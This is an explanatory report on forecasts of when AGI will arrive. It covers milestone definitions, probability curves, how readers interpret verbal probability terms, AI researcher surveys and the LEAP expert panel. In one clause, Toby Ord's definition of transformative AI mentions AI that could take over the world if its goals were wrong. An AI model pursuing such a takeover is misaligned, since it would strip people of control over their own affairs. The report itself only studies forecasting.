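# Is AGI within ten years likely or only possible? The forecasts, their spread, and what they mean for personal plans

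## What is being forecast, and what "likely" and "possible" mean in numbers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Published forecasts of its arrival from researchers, forecasters and company heads range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Governments and companies plan around these dates. People choosing a degree, a mortgage or a time to have children increasingly do too, because the benefits of such choices take ten years or more to arrive.

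When one informed person calls AGI within ten years likely and another calls it possible, they don't necessarily disagree. They may mean different systems by "AGI", give the same system different odds, or describe the same odds in different words. Until a listener knows which, they can't use either word to decide what to do differently.

### Four milestones and the gaps between them

Forecasters put dates on at least four events, and the easiest is the automation of coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls this milestone the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone while its engineers still did useful work,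 as long as losing them would hurt less than losing the AI.

Automated AI research is a harder target because research also involves choosing problems and judging what a result means. The same group calls this milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

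The next definition covers remote work in general. In 2023 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave their probabilities for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces their probability curves and quotes a stricter definition that Kokotajlo uses, which requires AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI as defined above is roughly as demanding as these two definitions.

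The hardest milestone includes physical work. A large survey of AI researchers asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A robot that could do a plumber's job, but at ten times a plumber's wage, would not meet that definition.

Some forecasters predict when AI will have a certain effect on the world rather than when it will have a certain ability. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He prefers this threshold for planning because plans made before AI reaches it are likely to be badly disrupted afterwards.

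Forecasts for different milestones can be compared only in a limited way. If a harder milestone includes an easier one, it can't be more likely than the easier one by any given year. So the probability of automated coding by 2028 sets an upper limit on the probability of AGI by 2028, which could be anywhere below it. This may not hold for every pair of milestones, because they are ordered here by expected difficulty, and a harder one may not include an easier one. For example, AI could in principle replace 99% of remote jobs while AI research stayed in the remaining 1%.

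Forecasters disagree about the lag between milestones as much as about the date of the first one. If automated researchers speed up AI progress enormously, the later milestones might follow within months. If progress depends on experience of particular jobs, or on experiments that take a fixed amount of time, they could take many years. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord put the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Someone certain that AI will automate coding in 2028 would expect AGI in 2030 if she assumes a two-year lag, but in 2043, outside the ten-year window, if she assumes a fifteen-year lag.

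Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares three published dates. Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in 2028. LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for an AGI that outperforms top-tenth professionals in non-physical work. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in a report of October 2026. The first two forecasts are 22 years apart but could both turn out right because they predict different things. The third has no definition, so nobody will be able to grade it at the end of 2027. By a low enough standard, it has already come true. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current frontier systems count as AGI.

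Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers see clearly from the valley but lose track of once they are in the mist. He doesn't conclude that the term is useless. Its vagueness is less of a problem for planning over ten years than for settling a bet.

### One curve, several numbers

Even when forecasters agree on the milestone, a forecast should spread probability over many years, and people report different points on the resulting curve. Most published curves rise quickly to an early peak and then decline slowly for decades.

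A lognormal curve has this shape and needs only two numbers, the median waiting time and σ (sigma), which measures how widely the probability spreads around the median. Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 chooses a median of 20 years and a σ of 1.

The mode, or peak of the curve, is the most probable moment. On her curve it falls after about 7.4 years, in 2034. But cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date, is only 16% at that point. It reaches 24% after ten years and 50% after twenty, which makes 2046 her median. Her 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, or from 2032 to the end of the century (5.6 to 72 years), which leaves a 20% chance of an outcome outside that range. A newspaper could accurately report her forecast as either "AGI in 2034" or "AGI in 2046".

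The same is true of real forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2026 curve, as Ord describes it, peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance by then, and has its median in 2030. Ord adds that when a forecaster names a year, most people think they can complain if that year arrives and nothing has happened.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It differs from the height of the curve, which falls partly because less probability remains. In the example, the hazard rate is about 1% in the second year, 4% in the tenth, and still about 3% in the fortieth, when the curve is already low. On this forecast, if AGI has not arrived by 2065, the chance that it arrives in the next year is nearly the same as it was in the mid-2030s.

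### From a median to a ten-year probability

Decisions usually depend on the chance that AGI arrives within some period, but forecasters usually publish a median date. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years, the probability that AGI has not arrived halves every m years, so the probability that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/m). A median of 20 years gives 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29%, which is a chance of about 3.4% each year. For a lognormal curve, the ten-year probability is Φ(ln(10/m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

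| Median | Constant hazard | Lognormal, narrow (σ = 0.5) | Lognormal, wide (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 92% | 76% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 years | 37% | 21% | 34% |
| 20 years | 29% | 8% | 24% |

As the bottom row shows, three forecasters who all give a median of 2046 can have ten-year probabilities of 8%, 24% and 29%. Starting from the narrow curve, widening σ from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability from 8% to 24%, while moving the median five years earlier raises it from 8% to 21%. The spread therefore matters about as much as the median, but forecasters state it far less often. A wider spread raises the ten-year probability when the median is more than ten years away, and lowers it when the median is five years away.

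The right shape depends on what one thinks AGI requires. A constant hazard suits someone who thinks it depends on an insight that could come in any year, while a narrow lognormal suits someone who trusts a trend and thinks they can see roughly where it leads. The difference is clearest after ten years without AGI. If the median wait was 20 years at the start, it would still be 20 years under a constant hazard, but about 11 years under the narrow lognormal and about 17 under the wide one.

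When a forecaster gives an 80% interval as well as a median, we can calculate σ for the rough conversion instead of guessing it. σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the interval's two ends, divided by 2.56. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, which gives roughly a 45% chance within ten years. The fit is loose because his curve isn't exactly lognormal, but his forecast can't reasonably be read as a confident prediction that transformative AI won't arrive in that time.

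Conditions attached to a forecast also change its probability. Some panels give a median on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. If such a forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and the panel thinks arrival before 2100 is 80% probable, the unconditional chance is 20%. Other forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose the ten-year chance is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. (The numbers are invented.) Including the possible slowdown moves the forecast from what its author would call likely to just below an even chance, without any change in views about the technology.

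### What people hear in the words

Most forecasts reach the public as words, and psychologists and intelligence analysts have studied for decades how poorly words convey probability. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds that meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

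Kent responded with a table in which "probable", or its synonym "likely", meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. He wanted no number for "possible" and reserved it for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, though he admitted that in ordinary speech people also use it for fairly low odds, below 40, 30 or 20%.

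A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that he had picked out the right problem word. It collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For "likely", 83% of the analysts chose a figure within ten points of 70%. For "possibly", the most common answer was 50%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of it, and the answers ranged from 10% to 80%. The peak at 50% may also be partly due to Wark's method, which recorded any range as its midpoint. An answer of 10% to 90%, for example, counted as 50%.

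Defining these words by rule helps less than one might hope. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a scale. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100%, "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" as 0 to 33%. It also keeps "more likely than not" as an extra term for anything above 50%, and advises authors to give a full distribution or a numerical range instead of these words whenever they can.

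Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the terms as the scale defines them. They showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. For "likely", 8% of people who had never seen the scale gave a range that stayed within the official one, compared with 16% of those who could open the scale with a click. The criterion was strict, since a lower bound of 60% disqualified an answer, and most people's ranges included values on both sides of 66%. "More likely than not" did better, with about 40% in both groups, no doubt partly because a range that starts at 50% is easier to stay inside.

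Readers also tend to take the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found this in every sample. *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) reports that, in this research, members of the public read "very likely", officially above 90%, as 62% on average. Printing the numbers next to the words raised the share of correct readings from 27% to only 40%, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported the study for the news site SciDev.Net.

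If people hear AGI forecasts in the same way, "likely" from someone who means 80% and "possible" from someone who means 40% could leave a listener with much the same impression. Words can also make similar forecasts sound further apart than they are. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance under 50%, though "not so far under". They disagree about whether it is likely, but their probabilities could be as little as ten points apart, which would change very few people's plans.

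From here on, "likely" means a probability above 50% within ten years, or by late 2036, and "possible" means roughly 10% to 50%. This bar for "likely" is lower than the IPCC's or Kent's, but it matches the median that forecasters publish, because a ten-year probability above 50% means a median less than ten years away, whatever the shape of the curve. Kent advised against attaching odds to "possible", but he also pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "unlikely", as his own table and the IPCC's would, makes it sound negligible. A forecast with a 20-year median and a narrow spread gives a probability of 8% within ten years, which is too low to count as "possible". The 50% line has no special significance, so someone whose estimate rises from 48% to 52% has no new reason to change jobs.

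### How "long" came to mean ten to twenty years

The meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines", the field's labels for early and late forecasts, have drifted even faster. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) observed that forecasts now called "long" would once have been called "short". Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. She cites a 2016 post of 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

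The ten-year window now ends in 2036, and the claim that took 8,500 words to argue is at the lower edge of "possible". Many of today's sceptics expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. On the curves above, medians in that range imply a probability of anywhere from 8% to 50% by 2036. Much of the argument, at least among people who follow AI closely, has moved from whether AGI within a few decades deserves attention at all to whether AGI within ten years is likely or only possible.

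The qualification about who follows AI closely matters. A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and said not in their lifetimes. One anecdote about one profession is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The reader thought the physicists might not know current AI well, and that people in technology might not know how hard the physics is.

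## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of its kind, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition. Over the four editions, the year by which researchers see an even chance of machines that can do everything has moved from 2061 to 2042.

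### The people and the question

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded the survey to six venues. For the latest edition, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 answers, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) (roughly, "It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), an article in the Hungarian business press, summarises the study.

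| Answers given | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Published accounts differ by a year on the 2022 figure. Portfolio has 2059, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, has 2060.)

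The fourth column, the one newspapers quote, gives forecast dates for the hardest of the milestones described earlier, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them for it yet. It also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so every year in the table is a forecast conditional on that assumption.

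The wording of the questions has barely changed since 2016, which makes the series more useful than a set of unrelated polls. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) mentions a 2019 follow-up by other researchers, but they reworded many of the questions, so the 2019 results aren't directly comparable with the rest. Before the series began, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave an even chance of a less demanding kind of machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The best-known survey medians have therefore moved from the 2040s to the 2060s and back to the 2040s.

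These forecasts are given as years, but we can use them to estimate a probability for the next decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition, reports a combined forecast of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of HLMI arriving each year if it hasn't already, fits both points almost exactly. If the latest forecast has the same shape, with its median moved to 2042, the chance that HLMI exists by late 2036 is about 38%. Two of those twelve years have passed without it, which lowers the chance over the next ten years to about 33%. Using a lognormal curve instead gives 35%.

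In this report's terms, a one-in-three chance of HLMI by 2036 is "possible" but some way short of "likely". HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI, so anyone who gives HLMI that chance should give AGI at least the same. How well the survey supports even this minimum depends on how AI Impacts derives its curve and on a second question it asked.

### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each survey respondent gave only three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve for waiting times, to each person's points. It then averaged everyone's cumulative probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

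Averaging forecasts can widen the range of likely dates without moving the median much. Suppose three researchers all assume a constant hazard, with median waits of 5, 20 and 100 years. They would put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 75%, 29% and 7%, an average of 37%. The averaged curve crosses 50% after about 18 years, close to the middle researcher's median. Its 80% interval runs from about 2 to 175 years, while the middle researcher's runs from 3 to 66.

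The width of a published curve reflects both how unsure each person is and how much they disagree with one another. Three researchers who were each nearly certain of a different date would also produce a wide average, though all would be confident and at least two would be wrong. A wide curve alone therefore doesn't show that individual experts are very uncertain.

The choice of average matters too. In the example, the middle researcher's probability within ten years is 29%, while the mean is 37%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and combining them both require judgement calls. For the 2016 edition, for example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 100 years as the median answer for a 50% chance of fully automated labour, but its combined curve reaches 50% only after about 120 years.

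Individual researchers' forecasts differ widely. When AI Impacts plotted those from the 2023 survey, it remarked that people "disagreed a lot". In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, a gap more than twice as large as the total change in the median forecast since then. Nobody has a good explanation for why forecasts differ so much depending on the continent where respondents trained.

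Disagreement hasn't obviously shrunk as AI has improved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 22% of them thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. Around 4% thought it could never exist. More than half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

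Together, the first three groups make up 66% of respondents, who expect AGI by 2031 or think it is already here. This doesn't mean AGI by 2031 has a 66% probability, because Cybernews asked each person for a date, not odds. The survey's definition is also easier to meet than HLMI, since it requires trained-human performance only on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Still, the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already exists, even though they all work on the same technology and were given the same definition.

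### Tasks against occupations

AI Impacts also asked a different, randomly chosen group of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this the full automation of labour.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every occupation. Full automation therefore can't come later than HLMI, yet respondents in every edition of the survey have put it decades later. The gap was more than a century in 2022 and is 56 years in the latest edition. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why, but they suggest that differences in the definitions and in how they framed the questions may be part of the reason.

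One plausible cause of the gap is the questions that came first. Respondents in the occupations group gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about full automation. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first, and may have pictured an impressive general-purpose machine without checking whether it could also do childcare or electrical work. If so, the later dates come from more careful thought. But the word "occupation" may also have made people think of unions, licences and customers who want a human, even though the instructions excluded such factors, in which case the HLMI dates would be better.

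For the next ten years, the forecast depends more on which of the two questions is used, HLMI or full automation, than on anything else in the survey. In the 2023 edition, the chance of full automation did not reach 10% until 2037. The latest median for full automation is 2098, which, assuming a constant hazard, implies a chance of about 9% over the next ten years, compared with about a third for HLMI. The same researchers' answers to these logically linked questions can therefore be cited to place AGI by 2036 well within "possible" or to place full automation just below it.

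A second framing effect depends on whether the question fixes the probability or the year. AI Impacts gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and gave others fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is this in 20 years?"). People given fixed years forecast later arrival, although both questions ask about the same probability curve and the answers should match. Someone asked for the 50% date may assume it is reasonably near, while someone asked about a particular year can always pick a low number.

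A modest difference in the answers can imply a large difference in the dates. In an invented example, one researcher puts the 50% date 20 years away, and a colleague with the same views puts the chance within 20 years at 30%. Assuming a constant hazard, the colleague's answer implies a median of 39 years and a 16% chance of HLMI within ten years, compared with 29% for the first researcher. AI Impacts uses both forms of the question and combines the answers, which evens out the bias but doesn't show which form comes closer to what people believe.

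Mowshowitz opened his commentary on the 2023 edition by calling it "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The contradictions suggest that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out while answering, since machine learning research rarely requires forecasts of when jobs such as surgery will be automated. The 2042 date is therefore much less certain than such a specific year implies. The 56-year gap between the answers to the two questions is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date over the whole series.

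The change between editions is more reliable than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should be roughly the same each time. Both dates have moved closer since 2022. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another five by the end of 2024, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier and then 18. Part of the first drop could come from the four added venues, but the simpler explanation is that researchers changed their minds because of ChatGPT, which came out between those two editions.

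### Who gets into the sample

With 1,580 respondents, ordinary sampling error on a percentage is at most about 2.5 points. But that margin assumes the respondents were a random sample of the people they represent, and nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. If half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2042, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the others think. Nobody believes it is near either end, but a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range, and the response rate has fallen with every edition.

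There is some evidence that the majority who didn't respond don't differ much from those who did. For the 2023 edition, Grace's team compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most groups answered at similar rates. This check can detect a bias linked to an observable trait, such as region, but not one linked to opinion, for instance if people who find the subject silly delete the email. Grace defends the method at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the 2023 edition leans towards alarm. That complaint concerns the survey's questions about catastrophe, and it would affect the dates only if alarmed researchers also expect HLMI sooner, which they probably do to some extent.

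Portfolio notes that the invitation list probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The sample is too small to measure the difference, but it suggests that a list drawn from academic venues produces later dates than a survey of the whole field would.

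*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a bias in the other direction, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both biases could be present, and nobody knows how large either one is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Selection effects are much stronger in surveys of people who work on AI safety, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to change careers to prepare for it. Such a group would forecast earlier dates than other researchers even if the evidence for early AGI were poor. In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, polled its participants, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers' choice of guests and the respondents' consent to publication filtered this group further.

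Selection also affected a recent series of video interviews in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talking about the dangers of superintelligence. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

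Because of this selection, agreement among the safety researchers is weak evidence, though they may still be right. Some of them joined because they had studied the evidence before others did, and they have probably spent more time on the question than the average NeurIPS author. But if 50 of 59 people at such a meeting expected AGI within ten years, a newcomer would learn little from the count and would have to examine their reasons. A count is more informative in the AI Impacts survey, because publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't require any belief about AGI.

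### Old answers from people who build AI

The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, so a headline this autumn that reads "researchers say 2042" describes views that are almost two years old. The HLMI median moved by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 editions. The Cybernews poll is far more recent, but it is too small and its wording too different to serve as an update.

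Newer survey responses wouldn't settle whether the researchers are right. Researchers are experts in building AI systems, which only partly overlaps with predicting how fast the field will move, and they lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that AI experts predicted progress over the past 18 months better than superforecasters and the public did, but still underestimated it.

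The AI Impacts series is good evidence of the range of opinion in the profession, and against claims that "the experts" agree. Taken together, researchers who publish at the main venues gave a roughly one-in-three chance that machines would be able to do everything by the mid-2030s, and they did so before most of the progress of the last two years. Treating AGI by 2036 as either a fringe idea or a settled matter is out of step with their forecasts.

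## Forecasting panels and public forecasting sites

Forecasting panels and public forecasting sites collect forecasts more often than AI Impacts does, and they score those that can be checked against events. Two of the best known still disagree widely about the next ten years. One expert panel's answers from spring 2026 imply a roughly 15% chance of AGI by late 2036. In October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a "general AI system" by the same date at 75%.

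### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month through 2028. When the institute introduced the panel, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most LEAP experts study AI or its effects and few build the most advanced systems. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

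The mix of professions seems to have little effect on the forecasts. The institute compared the four expert groups on questions from the first three waves and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post defines it instead as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no cost limit.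 The forecast dates presumably refer to the longer definition, which appears next to the results.

The longer definition is stricter than the one used here for AGI, because AI that lagged behind in even one occupation wouldn't meet it. A system that its developer kept for internal use wouldn't qualify either.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

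Headlines usually quote 2050 and leave out the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The ten-year window closes before 2039, the earliest date the institute published, so any figure for it depends on an assumed curve. A lognormal curve fitted to the three dates gives about 13% by the end of 2036, and a straight line from zero gives about 16%. Both figures fall under "possible", near the bottom of the range.

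Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 99%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2039, if it arrives before 2100, at 60%, 25% and 10%. Multiplying the medians gives 20%, which is also the median of the panellists' own overall chances if they come in the same order on both questions. But if the second and third panellists swap their answers to the second question, the median overall chance is only 8%. Real panellists are probably closer to the first case, since most reasons for expecting AGI at all are also reasons for expecting it early.

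A second approximation may make the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 look too low. For similar questions in an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked each panellist for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and published the group's median answer for each (*Wave 2*, 2025). If it did the same for AGI, the interval from 2039 to 2065 reflects how unsure a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each made up about half of the total variation across LEAP's early questions. If the split is the same for AGI dates, including both would widen the curve and raise the chance by the end of 2036 from about 13% to about 19%. AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves, so its figures already include disagreement.

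Other answers from the same wave suggest that the strict definition of AGI lowers the forecast. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other is a product of medians. But the experts seem to think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did without beating top professionals in every occupation. The 35% is probably the more relevant figure for judging whether plans made now will survive the 2030s.

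The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only one benchmark, but most of the progress the experts expected on it by the end of the year had already happened.

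Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's importance in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters raised their answers by about 0.4 of a level and the experts by 0.2. In the first three waves, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters wherever the two disagreed, but superforecasters now give the earlier date for AGI, though only by three years. The ninth and tenth waves covered AI's risks and benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, so they don't update the AGI dates.

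### Forecasting a vote

LEAP asked its members whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it will exist. The institute words questions this way so that it can score them by counting votes, because people will probably still be arguing about whether AGI has arrived after it has.

The wording of a question led to an error in LEAP's first report. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of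 the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

titotal worked out how far the answers can diverge. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that if it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and that if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The share of votes she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is her best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as it did. If it had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more probable case. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question. So nobody knows which question the 23% answers.

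The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panellists. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the approach. He argued that even if a stubborn panellist will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, it's still useful to have that person predict what the others will say. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error concerned one question out of 18, but pointed out that this question was the closest to what most readers want to know. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, had a separate objection in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Respondents had only three scenarios to choose from, and even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so anyone who expected less than that had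 no option to choose.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this because panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, though their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. The most likely distortion is that the dates are too late, since most members would have to be satisfied that no non-physical occupation was left out, and the evidence for that would take time to gather. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 might reasonably name 2037 or 2038. Forecasts for dates this distant also lose the advantage of scoring, because the institute plans waves only through 2028 and there may be no panel left to vote in 2050.

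### If AI matches the best AI researchers

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study of how much AI progress would speed up once AI could do AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports answers from eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and from ten superforecasters. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency or built an accurate record on a public forecasting site.

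The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts larger computers and better algorithms together. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast.

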